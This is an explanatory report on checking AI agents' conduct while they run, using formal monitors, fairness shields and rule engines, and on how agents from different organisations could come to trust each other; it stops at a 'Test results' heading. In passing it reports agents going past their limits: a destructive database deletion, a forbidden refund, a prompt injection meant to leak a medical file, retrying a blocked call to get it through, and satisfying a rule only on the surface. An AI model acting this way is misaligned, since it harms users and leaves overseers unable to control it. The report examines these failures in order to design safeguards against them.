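# Checking the ethical conduct of AI agents while they run, and establishing trust between agents

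## Agents, runtime checks and the need for trust between agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. It can send an email, change a booking or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent's operator may therefore want a runtime check, which tests the agent's plan, message or action while it is working, so that an unethical action can be stopped before it takes effect. When agents from two organisations deal with each other, each organisation may want evidence that the other's agent is also being checked. The shared identities, credentials, proofs and records that could provide this evidence are called a trust layer, or trust fabric.

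Agents already book travel, compare prices and negotiate terms for people, as Andrew Shikiar wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He asks who or what is on the other end of such a transaction, and how anyone would confirm it. Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes sign-in standards, so he has an interest in the open standards he recommends, but his question is valid whether or not they are the right remedy.

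Suppose a passenger who uses a wheelchair needs a different flight. Her agent, run by a travel company, asks the airline's agent to rebook her. Three rules should govern the agents' exchange.

1. Disclose no more medical information than the rebooking needs. The airline has to know the size of the wheelchair, the type of battery and whether she can manage steps. It does not have to know her diagnosis.
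2. Do not mislead. Her agent may not invent a hospital appointment to get an earlier seat, and the airline's agent may not call a flight full when it has room.
3. Treat customers alike. She should get the same choice of flights at the same fares as anyone else in her position.

The disclosure rule applies mainly to her agent, the equal treatment rule mainly to the airline's agent, and the rule against misleading to both. So each side depends on conduct that only the other side can check.

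### The agent loop and the action boundary

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. One turn of the loop for the passenger's agent runs roughly as follows.

1. The program around the model gives it text to read: her request, the travel company's instructions, a list of tools, and the results of earlier steps.
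2. The model plans. It might conclude that it should ask which of tomorrow's flights can carry a powered wheelchair.
3. The model proposes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here the tool sends messages, the recipient is the airline's agent, and the inputs include the exact wording.
4. The surrounding program carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads on its next turn.

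The action boundary lies between the proposal and its execution. Before that point, the program can discard the message without harm, but afterwards the airline has it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, make the same distinction between drafting an email, which is reversible, and sending one, which is not, and they want stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo. Disclosure is the clearest example, because the airline can reverse a mistaken booking but cannot unlearn a diagnosis. Even a search for flights that accept passengers on home oxygen reveals as much as a sentence in a message would.

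The simplest check at this boundary is to have a person approve the action. In Anthropic's own products, the user can set each kind of action to always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. The company concedes that people sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of steps. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can instead present a whole plan for approval before it starts. This takes less of the user's attention, but the user approves the plan without seeing the messages the agent will later write. A plan to "ask the airline for an accessible flight" is unobjectionable, but any disclosure would happen in the wording of the request, which has not been written yet.

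### Training, checking and auditing

A developer can also shape an agent's conduct through training before the agent is used. Anthropic constructs ambiguous scenarios and reinforces the model's choice to pause and ask. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Training can shape conduct even in situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but it produces only a tendency and can't guarantee how the agent will act in its next message. Attackers can also try to override that tendency through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material that the agent has to read. For example, a line hidden in a hotel's web page might tell the passenger's agent to forward her medical file. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors traffic and employs outside testers, but says that even together these measures don't guarantee protection.

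Tomašev and colleagues describe a less noticeable failure that can occur when agents delegate tasks. A trained model complies with any request that does not trigger a hard prohibition, so a request that is slightly wrong for its context can pass down a chain of agents without any of them questioning it.

A runtime check applies to the particular message, whether a fault in it comes from poor training, an injected instruction or an honest mistake. However, the check is limited to one proposed action and whatever context its designer supplies, and it can stop only what its rules, or a second AI model acting as judge, can recognise. It can catch a diagnosis in an outgoing message, but it usually can't detect unequal treatment, because an airline's offer to one passenger may look proper until someone compares it with the offers to five hundred others.

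That comparison belongs in an audit. An auditor has the traces, the ordered records of what each agent read, wrote and did, and can spend weeks comparing thousands of passengers. The findings come too late to affect whether a given passenger flies. An audit is also limited by any gaps in the traces, so an operator who wants its benefits has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong.

### From Arkin's governor to language-model agents

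The idea of using a separate module to check an autonomous system's actions is older than language models. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech are generally credited with the first implementation, an "ethical governor" for weapons with automated targeting. The governor was separate from the system it restrained. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how it evaluated plans before execution and prohibited any that violated a prescribed constraint. The constraints came from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the requirement that force be proportional.

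Arkin later adapted the design for healthcare. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a 2017 version for a robot that assisted people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The robot intervened when either of them broke a rule of conduct. Winfield and colleagues built a variant, the consequence engine, which simulates each candidate action and filters the actions by their predicted outcomes. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces this work to recent designs that combine learned risk assessment with explicit reasoning about obligations. It also criticises governors and consequence engines for judging single actions or short plans and ignoring how conduct accumulates, the same problem as in the example of the airline's five hundred offers.

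*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a deeper objection by asking how a governor could classify the situation correctly in a war where fighters may wear no uniform. A rule against attacking civilians does not protect a civilian whom the machine has mistaken for a soldier. This problem is harder for checks on language-model agents, because an agent's message can be any sentence, whereas a weapon chooses among a few actions. A person or program must decide whether "she cannot sit for more than two hours" counts as medical information, and whether the airline needs it.

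### Ethics, law and permissions

Arkin's governor, for all its name, enforced law and military orders. Much the same looseness surrounds current products.

A security permission defines what an agent may do. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives a sample authorisation for a shopping agent that may place orders but not open the administration pages. The agent may spend up to 250,000 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) per transaction and act at most twenty times an hour, only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time. It could obey all these limits and still give false information in every order. A legal duty applies because a legislature, regulator or court imposed it, and it can differ between jurisdictions. An ethical requirement concerns what the agent owes the people it affects, whether or not any permission or statute mentions it.

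The passenger's agent has permission to send messages, and inventing a hospital appointment may well break no law, but it plainly misleads. The other two rules overlap with privacy and discrimination law in many countries, but they don't match it exactly. For example, a consent form might make it lawful to send the airline her entire medical file, even though that is far more than the rebooking needs.

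Most of what vendors sell as ethical enforcement seems to enforce permissions, law or company policy, though nobody appears to have counted. Aegis is a clear example. Mazzocchetti (2026) presents it in *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* on behalf of the company that develops it, and argues that compliance should be a condition of execution because training is too soft and review comes too late. Every output must pass a check against an "Immutable Ethics Policy Layer", which holds whatever policy people wrote into it in advance. Mazzocchetti disclaims any general solution to machine ethics, yet writes that the system's proofs show that a machine could not have acted unethically even if it wanted to. But such a proof shows at most that the output conformed to the policy. If the policy omits equal treatment, a discriminatory offer passes the check with a valid proof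 attached.

### Why an internal check is no evidence to an outsider

Agents do much of their communication with tools and with each other through two open protocols, which are shared conventions for how programs exchange messages. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, and agents use it to reach tools (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent can hand work to another. The passenger's agent might use MCP to read her calendar and A2A to write to the airline's agent, which would then use MCP to search the airline's booking system.

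Neither the Model Context Protocol (MCP) nor A2A checks agents' conduct. MCP's specification (2026) recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't mandate how users interact with the model, so an application can conform to it and still let tool calls run unchecked. Microsoft has drafted a gateway that intercepts tool calls, but the functions listed in its *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) are for security: authentication, rate limits, message signing and audit. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) found that neither MCP's November 2025 revision nor A2A's May 2026 revision includes a tamper-evident log, one in which any later alteration would show. Whether an outsider can rely on a record of an agent's actions therefore depends on whoever keeps it.

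A2A goes further and treats the other agent as opaque. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, an agent has no access to its counterpart's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It receives an agent card, a file in which the other agent's operator describes what that agent can do and how to reach it, and then a task number and a series of status reports. There are good commercial reasons for this. For example, an airline does not want to reveal its pricing logic to every agent that contacts it.

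Suppose the agents of two travel companies send an airline the same message, but only one company checks its agent's outgoing messages. The airline cannot tell from the message which company that is. Adding the sentence "my operator checks my messages" would not help, because the unchecked agent can send it too. Even if the airline learned that a check exists, it would not know which rules the check applies, on whose authority, or whether it covered this message. The passenger's side has a similar problem. If the airline's agent replies that no accessible seat is free before Thursday, the reply alone does not show whether that is true. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025), which uses the example of a holiday booking involving airlines and hotels, describes the inability to build "differentiated trust" at the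 start of a dialogue as a fundamental limitation of current agents.

The airline can protect its booking system by restricting what outside agents may do and inspecting whatever they send. It still cannot verify the passenger's stated needs this way, so it has to take them on trust. These measures also don't help the passenger, who cannot inspect the airline's offers to other people.

### Signatures and certificate authorities

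Digital signatures, which are already used on the web, solve part of this problem. A party generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it hands out. Software uses the private key and a message to compute a short code, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message, and the test fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone who held the private key signed exactly this message, but it does not show that the message is true.

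To establish whose key it is, an organisation called a certificate authority verifies that a party controls a name, usually a web domain, and then signs a certificate that ties the name to a public key. Browsers come with a list of authorities they accept, and the padlock beside a web address depends on that list. Shikiar takes this system as his precedent, saying that shoppers began to give card numbers to strangers' websites once the industry had settled on one shared standard for this kind of verification.

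A2A also uses web certificates, so the passenger's agent can confirm that a reply came from the airline's domain. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that these certificates authenticate "domains, not conduct". The airline's certificate would be just as valid if its agent quoted wheelchair users a higher fare. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues add that web access control developed around people who start a session and give consent themselves, and that it handles authority passed from a person to an agent poorly. They propose extending the certificate into a more general credential, a signed statement on any subject about an agent, which an outsider can check if it accepts the issuer.

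### Six bases of trust

Credentials are only one thing an agent might go on. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, distinguish six bases of trust, which in the rebooking would look like this:

- Brief: the agent presents a verifiable credential, usually one that a third party has signed, such as an auditor's statement that the airline's agent offers wheelchair users the same fares.
- Claim: the agent describes itself and nobody verifies the description, as when its card lists accessible rebooking among its skills.
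- Proof: cryptography or special hardware supplies evidence of what a program did, for instance that a disclosure filter ran on the passenger's message before it left.
- Stake: the agent's operator puts up money and loses it for misconduct, so that an airline whose agent lied about free seats would forfeit a deposit.
- Reputation: others report on past dealings, and the passenger's agent consults the ratings that earlier travellers' agents gave the airline.
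- Constraint: technical limits reduce the harm an agent can do whatever its intentions, as when the travel company never gives its agent access to the medical file.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism suffices. They compared designs and known attacks and did not run an experiment, but the individual weaknesses are hard to dispute. An issuer can be careless, a card can contain false claims, and raters can collude. A deposit deters only misconduct that somebody detects. Proof is the strongest of the six within its scope, but it guarantees integrity and not good values, since an agent can prove that it faithfully executed a harmful policy. Hu and Rong read A2A as relying mainly on claim and constraint, with some brief from web certificates and access tokens. This works tolerably among firms that already know each other and keep lists of approved partners, but it gives the passenger's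 agent little basis for trusting an airline it has never dealt with.

They propose combining the six in tiers that require more evidence as the potential harm rises. Read-only queries could rely on claims and credentials, small reversible payments would need signed instructions and receipts, and ethically sensitive or life-critical actions would need every mechanism, including human oversight. The rebooking does not clearly belong in one tier. The fare is a small payment that the airline can refund, but the message requesting the rebooking may contain health information, which cannot be taken back once it is shared. A system that assigned tiers by transaction value would allow that message under the requirements for small payments.

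## Which ethical requirements can be checked while an agent runs

A runtime check has only the trace so far and the next proposed action, so it can decide some ethical requirements and not others, however well someone builds it. Computer scientists identified this limit for security policies two decades before language-model agents, and their results also apply to the three rules of the rebooking.

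### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that a mechanism that follows a program step by step, and halts it when its next step would break a policy, can enforce only safety properties. A safety property rules out some bad event. Any run that violates it does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Formally, a set of runs G is a safety property if, for every run σ outside G, there is some i such that every continuation of σ[..i], the first i steps of σ, is also outside G.

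One of his examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on rejects any attempt to send. If the file is a medical record, this rule is crude but usable for the passenger's agent.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the airline's agent answering a request. A monitor can never identify a moment of violation, because even after three days of silence the answer could still come. With a deadline, such as "answer within ten minutes", the requirement becomes a safety property, because it is violated once ten minutes pass without an answer. But a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce the deadline, since halting the agent neither stops time nor produces an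 answer. Schneider accordingly notes that such monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. A monitor that can also insert actions can do more, for example by passing the request to a human clerk after nine minutes.

An agent that never acts breaks no prohibition, so a check that enforces prohibitions can work perfectly while the service remains poor. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested customer-service agents on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. On the airline tasks that called for a refusal, an agent with a check on its booking changes succeeded in all four attempts at every task. On the airline tasks where the policy permitted a change, the same agent succeeded in all four attempts at only 19% of tasks, the same as an agent with no check.

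Kang and colleagues also prove that checking actions is sufficient only if every first violation occurs at an action that triggers the check. Suppose the passenger's agent must ask for her consent before it opens her medical record. A check on outgoing messages comes too late, because the agent has already broken the rule by the time it writes one. Their system tracks the agent's place in a graph of the required steps and reminds it of the next one. This raised the average share of tasks with four correct attempts from 42% to 62% across the three domains. In telecom, where the order of steps matters most, the share rose from 19% to 61%, compared with 20% with the action check alone. But the reminders are advisory, and an agent can get a blocked call through by immediately repeating it.

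Some requirements apply to all of a system's runs taken together rather than to each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a service that must have a mean response time under one second over all its runs. Whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were. An ordinary trace property is a set P of permitted traces, and a system whose set of traces is T satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted *sets* of traces, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. Equal treatment, measured by grant rates over all runs, is also a hyperproperty.

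### Disclosure and misleading statements

A check can block a message that states a diagnosis, but the disclosure rule is not strictly a safety property, because whether a message reveals a diagnosis depends on what the agent would have written had the diagnosis been different. If the agent asks for a seat near the toilet only when a passenger has a bowel condition, the request discloses the condition without using any medical terms. A rule against this kind of information flow is a hyperproperty, and Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent such flows actually enforce a stricter policy that rules them out.

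For the passenger's agent, the substitute could be a form with one field for each of the three facts the airline needs. Code can reject anything else at the action boundary. The check then enforces the travel company's definition of "needed". It will also block some harmless messages, such as one mentioning that the passenger's chair folds.

Whether a statement is misleading depends on facts that the trace may not contain. If the airline's agent says a flight is full, a check against the airline's seat inventory can block the claim if it is false, but only the airline can run that check. The travel company could look for the hospital appointment in the passenger's calendar, but a missing entry proves little because people don't enter everything there.

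True statements can also mislead. A passenger who is told, accurately, "There are no seats on the nine o'clock flight" may still believe that she has to wait until Thursday, even though the 9.40 flight has room. To judge that sentence, a check would have to estimate what she will infer from it and, on most accounts of deception, what the speaker intended, and it can't determine either from the words alone.

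### Equal treatment in numbers

Suppose that in one month the airline's agent grants 60 of 100 rebooking requests from passengers who do not use wheelchairs and 45 of 100 from passengers who do. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 7 points. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 1 to 29 points, which is some evidence of a difference, but the difference could be trivial or large. No single refusal among the 55 to wheelchair users can be identified as the violation, because each may have had a good reason.

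The gap also depends on which requests count. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two common measures of fairness, using a bank's loans as an example. Demographic parity compares the share of all applicants in each group who get a loan, while equal opportunity compares that share only among applicants who would repay it. For the airline, the second measure might include only passengers whose requests it could physically fulfil. If 25 of the wheelchair users asked for flights on aircraft whose hold doors were too small for their chairs, the airline granted 45 of the remaining 75 requests, or 60%, and the gap disappears. Whether to exclude those 25 requests is a moral question, because the airline chose the aircraft.

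A safety check can itself create such a gap. Blocking additional runs never breaks a safety property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a hyperproperty. Suppose the airline would grant 60% of requests from either group, but the travel company's disclosure filter holds back 25 of the 100 messages sent for wheelchair users because they contain medical terms. Again, only 45 of the 100 get their flights. By enforcing the disclosure rule, the filter has contributed to unequal outcomes under another of the three rules.

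### Fairness monitors

A fairness monitor keeps such a comparison up to date. After each decision, the monitors of Henzinger and colleagues give an interval for the measure with a confidence level, and each update took less than a millisecond in their experiments. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) describes a version for lending that maintains one interval per group and reports the difference between them. It needs 97.5% confidence in each group's interval to reach 95% confidence in the difference.

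Such guarantees require a lot of data. A simple monitor for the airline could use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for independent decisions at any sample size. After 100 requests per group, each group's true grant rate would be within about 15 points of the observed rate. If the observed gap were 15 points, the true gap could then be anywhere between −15 and +45 points. If the observed gap stayed the same, the monitor would need about 390 requests from each group to rule out a true gap of zero. Sharper methods need fewer, but an airline with a dozen wheelchair users a month would still wait a long time for an answer.

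Checking fairness repeatedly gives a monitor more chances to be wrong. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish a monitor that has a 95% probability of being right at any given moment from one that has a 95% probability of being right at every moment of the run. Over an unlimited run, the first kind will almost surely be wrong at least once. An airline that suspends its agent at the first alarm therefore needs the second kind, which has wider confidence intervals. Cano and colleagues also show that no monitor can establish long-run fairness without assumptions about how the system changes, since an agent that has refused everyone so far might later accept everyone.

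### Fairness shields

Unlike these monitors, which only raise warnings, a fairness shield can change decisions. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a shield that receives each person's group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it. The shield compares the expected future cost of accepting the recommendation with that of reversing it. The calculation works backwards from the end of a fixed period and assigns infinite cost to any outcome in which the gap exceeds the limit, so the shield keeps the final gap within the limit at the lowest expected cost.

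The tests used classifiers trained on standard datasets about credit, income, bank marketing and criminal justice. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the permitted gap at the end of the period in 44% of cases under demographic parity and 65% under equal opportunity. With the shield, they never did. At a limit of 10 points, the loss of accuracy stayed below 9% for demographic parity, but it exceeded 50% for equal opportunity on German credit data, a loss that can leave a classifier close to useless for its original purpose.

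The choice of period also matters, because decisions can be fair within each period but unfair overall. Suppose, to adapt an example from Cano and colleagues, that 99 wheelchair users and one other passenger ask to rebook on Monday, and the airline refuses them all. On Tuesday, one wheelchair user and 99 others ask, and the airline accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero on each day, but over the two days the airline has accepted 1% of wheelchair users and 99% of everyone else. A shield that starts afresh each period can miss this. In the experiments, such a shield still kept the cumulative gap within bounds in 96% of demographic-parity runs, and a shield that recalculated from the full history did so in all of them.

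Shields of this kind may do nothing for a long time and then overturn every decision that would cross the limit. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, make the correction gradual and random. In their simplest case, a platform divides advertising space between two companies with equal bids, so each should get half. If company A's share so far is μ, one of the functions they tested overturns further decisions in A's favour with probability 4(μ − 0.5)². That is 4% at a share of 0.6, 16% at 0.7 and 64% at 0.9. They prove that such a shield can keep the running figure within a tolerated range with high probability (a form of safety) and bring it into a narrower range in the long run (liveness).

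Across 18 combinations of dataset and classifier, the final gap averaged 2.6 points with the energy shield, compared with 3.6 and 7.2 points with two of the 2024 shields. However, the 7.2-point shield changed only about 6 decisions in 500, while the energy shield changed about 25. The energy shield's advantage was consistency, since its final gap was outside the narrower range of 7.5 points in one combination, compared with five for the 7.2-point shield.

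None of these experiments involved an agent that negotiates in free text. An airline's agent can treat people differently through which flights it mentions first or how hard it tries to help, and a record of grants and refusals doesn't show either. A shield might also close the gap by refusing the next passenger who does not use a wheelchair, even though there is a seat for him. The averages would then match, but he could fairly complain that the airline didn't treat him the same as other passengers. For the rebooking, monitoring followed by an inquiry seems the better default, unless the shield is only allowed to make corrections by granting more requests.

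### From a principle to a testable rule

All these methods need a rule that a program can evaluate, but organisations usually start with principles. One way to make principles checkable is to write them into a constitution, a set of values and rules. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) encodes 16 principles from the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, including fair treatment, suitability, proper sourcing and bias mitigation. Each principle has evaluation criteria and a prompt that a judge model can use to criticise an answer.

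Sarkar separates three kinds of evidence. Code can check whether a cited provision exists and whether an answer has the required format. Checking whether the agent should have referred a question to a qualified person requires a label attached to the task beforehand. Ideally an expert would write this label, but Sarkar generated the labels from templates. A judge model assesses the remaining principles, and its answers of "yes", "partial" and "no" become scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, so an answer that fails a principle still earns almost a third of the marks for it.

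While the agent runs, a rule monitor enforces a small part of this. For example, it turns the principle of proper sourcing into a requirement to cite at least one provision. In a trial on 12 tasks with a very simple, non-learning agent, the monitor reduced the number of tasks with unsafe actions from four to one. Some improvement was inevitable because the trial defined unsafe actions as violations of the monitor's own rules. In two further trials with a small language model, on eight tasks each, the monitor never intervened. The model satisfied the rule by citing a provision every time it answered, but it sometimes failed to refer questions it should have. The rule checked only that a citation was present, although the principle requires adequate support for the answer.

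Sarkar reports that two nominally identical trials produced referral rates of 1.0 and 0.5 on the tasks that called for referral. Only two of the eight tasks were in that category, so the difference amounts to a single task. Sarkar warns about this result, which is too little evidence for choosing a safeguard.

Most duties also have exceptions, which a simple condition like "cite a provision" does not capture. Robotics researchers who write social, legal and ethical rules for machines often give each rule a trigger, a required response and its exceptions. For example, the passenger's agent could have a rule that when the airline asks about her health, it sends only the listed fields unless she has agreed to send more. A normative supervisor, a module that works out which of an agent's available actions comply with its norms, can express this rule in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions.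 In basic deontic logic, an act is permitted if there is no duty to refrain from it.

Some versions of deontic logic also cover what an agent ought to do after it has broken a rule. If the diagnosis has already reached the airline, the agent should tell the passenger and ask the airline to delete it. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't make it do either. Someone still has to decide what the passenger needs to disclose before the logic can be of any use.

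### How precise the rule is and how firm the enforcement

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) classifies policies by how strictly they are defined and how they are enforced. Definitions range from strict to fuzzy, and enforcement ranges from hard (deterministic) to soft (reliant on a learned model that may fail). Code can enforce a ban on listed words, which is strict, but "prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a trained classifier. Baracaldo considers both pairings of definition and enforcement sound. The scheme doesn't cover regulations such as the EU's data protection law until someone breaks them down into requirements that a machine can enforce.

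She mainly criticizes what she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which developers write a strict rule only into the model's prompt when they could enforce it with a hard mechanism. She cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Access control would have prevented the deletion. She thinks the instruction was still worth giving to guide the agent's plans.

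The same principle can appear at several places in this framework, depending on how someone words it:

| Version of the rule | Definition | Enforcement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send only chair size, battery type and ability to manage steps | Strict | Hard: code rejects other fields | Unusual needs that she has to explain |
| Do not hint at a diagnosis | Fuzzy | Soft: a judge model reads the message | Hints that the judge overlooks |
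| Do not call a flight full while the inventory shows seats | Strict | Hard, but only the airline can apply it | True statements that mislead |
| Keep the gap in grant rates under 5 points per 1,000 requests | Strict | A shield can guarantee it | Differences in fares, effort and courtesy |

The gap rule does not fit the scheme well. Baracaldo treats randomness as a sign that enforcement carries no guarantee, but an energy shield acts randomly and has proven bounds on how often it fails. It would be more accurate to ask what a mechanism guarantees, with what probability and under which assumptions.

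Each strict version replaces a judgement about what someone owes the passenger with a measurable condition. Runtime checks may therefore enforce something other than ethics, but the usual reply is that a partial rule still prevents the clear cases. This is convincing for disclosure, because a form with three fields stops the agent from sending the whole medical file, which is the worst thing it could do. If the form wrongly blocks a message, the agent can ask the passenger. Partial rules can also be combined. Schneider shows that several monitors in tandem enforce all their policies at once, although together they also block every harmless action that any one of them would block.

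The reply is much weaker when the agent can satisfy the measurable condition without respecting the principle, as Sarkar's model did by citing something every time. An operator can look for such cases by recording how often each rule intervenes and for which customers. If a rule has not intervened in thousands of runs, either the agent behaves well or the rule tests the wrong thing, and the operator has to read a sample of the traces to find out which.

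## Blocking actions with explicit rules

An organisation can use a rule monitor to enforce a rule that a program can evaluate. The monitor is ordinary code at the action boundary that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes, and it works without the agent's cooperation.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor called FORGE in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Most of them work at American universities, but one works at the chip maker NVIDIA and another at Langroid, which makes one of the agent frameworks that FORGE supports. If the passenger's agent proposed a message to the airline, FORGE would handle it as follows.

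1. It intercepts the call. FORGE wraps the function that carries out tool calls, so the message waits there and nothing reaches the airline yet.
2. It brings its records up to date. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The monitor waits until the graph contains everything that led to this call.
3. It collects facts. These include the tool's name and arguments (here the recipient and the contents of each field), the verified identity behind the call, and relevant state, such as whether someone has given an approval.
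4. It evaluates the rules. A single "deny" blocks the call even if other rules allow it. If at least one rule allows the call and none denies it, the call may proceed. If the rules say neither, the operator's default applies.
5. It releases the call to the tool or blocks it. After a block, the agent receives an explanation and can try again.

FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language that database researchers developed. Given a finite set of facts, a Datalog program always finishes and reaches the same answer. That matters because the agent has to wait for the verdict.

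A monitor can also amend a call. For example, FORGE can add a login credential to a web request after approving it, so the agent never has to hold the credential. A monitor can also ask a person for approval. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework with three verdicts: permit, review and deny. AgentBound consults the authority delegated to the agent, the owner's signed rules of conduct, and the receiving site's declaration of what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it. It then applies the strictest verdict from these sources and combines any conditions they set. In the rebooking, the travel company's permission might cover all messages to airlines while the passenger's own rules require her approval for anything about her health. The verdict would then be "review". Her approval would satisfy that condition,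 but it could not override a denial from another source.

Finally, AgentBound records the decision in a receipt that lists the proposed action, the exact version of each set of rules, the separate verdicts and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt and the AgentBound service countersigns it. An auditor who has the old rules can then repeat the evaluation and check whether the result is the same. AgentBound is still a proposal from Kaul and Lan at eBay, with a benchmark design but no test results.

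### One rule and two calls

AgentSpec, a rule language that Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. Suppose the passenger's agent sends messages by filling in a form with named fields. The rule that medical details go only to the airline's assistance desk might then look like this, in simplified notation:

```
rule       medical_details_to_desk_only
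trigger    the agent proposes send_message
condition  can_manage_steps or health_notes is filled in,
           and the recipient is not assistance_desk
response   block, and name the fields to remove
```

First the agent writes to the assistance desk. It gives the wheelchair's size and battery type and sets `can_manage_steps` to "no". The trigger matches, but the condition is false because the recipient is the assistance desk, so the message goes out.

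Next the agent asks the airline's sales agent for a seat on the 9.40 flight, and again fills in `can_manage_steps`. This time the condition is true, so the monitor discards the message and tells the agent which field to remove. The agent sends the request again with only the flight and the date, and the monitor lets it through.

Anyone can read this rule and predict what it will do, which is an advantage over a trained model. But the rule is entirely literal, so if the form has a free-text box, the agent could write "she can't climb stairs" there and the rule wouldn't block it. The rule would also let the agent send her whole diagnosis to the assistance desk, because it restricts who receives medical details but not how much they receive.

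Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues published in 2025, controls an agent's privileges for each tool call. In Progent, the same rule would let the agent fill in the medical fields only when the recipient is the assistance desk. Palumbo and colleagues, who propose a competing approach, class both languages as deterministic and able to express complex conditions, but unable to track information from one step to the next or from one agent to another. Their comparison covers features, not test results.

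### Rules about order

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier, such as the rule that it must have the passenger's consent before it opens her medical record. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a "before" rule for such cases. In logical notation, for a passenger p:

∀t [open_record(p) at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t (ask_consent(p) at t′, with the answer "yes")]

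The agent may open a passenger's record only after it has asked that passenger for consent and she has agreed.

To test a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far and translates both the trace and the rules into logic. It then uses Z3, an automated solver, to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy every rule. If the call would open a record without consent, no continuation could satisfy the rules, so Agent-C rejects it. A rule that the agent must later delete its copy of the record doesn't block the call, because the agent can still comply. If the agent tries to finish without deleting the copy, the run ends in an error state.

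With open-weight models, whose word probabilities are available, Agent-C can discard the faulty call and let the model continue from just before it. With commercial models, it has to resend the whole prompt, which uses more text.

Agent-C's rules can also look up facts that are not in the conversation. In one test, a customer who had paid by card demanded a refund to his PayPal account, but the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions contained the policy. The Agent-C rule checks the payment method against the order database, so the customer's insistence does not affect the result.

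### Rules about where information came from

FORGE can also express rules that track sensitive information. An operator labels certain sources as sensitive, and the rules extend the label to any event that depends on a sensitive one. If the operator labels the passenger's medical file, the label spreads to the agent's summary of the file and then to a message based on the summary. A message requesting "a seat near the toilet" fills in no medical field, so the AgentSpec-style rule would let it through. FORGE would block it unless it went to the assistance desk.

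FORGE cannot trace each word in a message to its source, so it treats everything the model writes as dependent on the whole conversation history. Once the agent has read the medical file, all its later messages carry the label, even a question about when the 9.40 flight lands. The rule then has the same effect as Schneider's crude ban on sending anything after reading a file.

Splitting the work between several agents reduces the problem. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose shared memory could let health details from a private chat reach the user's manager. They replaced the single assistant with four agents, each with its own memory, and put FORGE between them. In their example, the manager's agent asks the personal agent whether Alex, the user, is free this week. The first reply mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress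 over a failed pitch. A rule forbids giving reasons, so FORGE blocks the reply. To revise it, the model receives only the rejected reply and the objection, not Alex's files, so it can remove details but can't look up new ones. The second reply gives only the times when he is free.

FORGE can follow information between these four agents because one operator has installed it around all of them. The airline's agent belongs to a different operator, so the label on the passenger's data has no effect after a message reaches that agent. Whether the assistance desk then passes her details to the sales agent depends on the airline's own checks.

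### Test results

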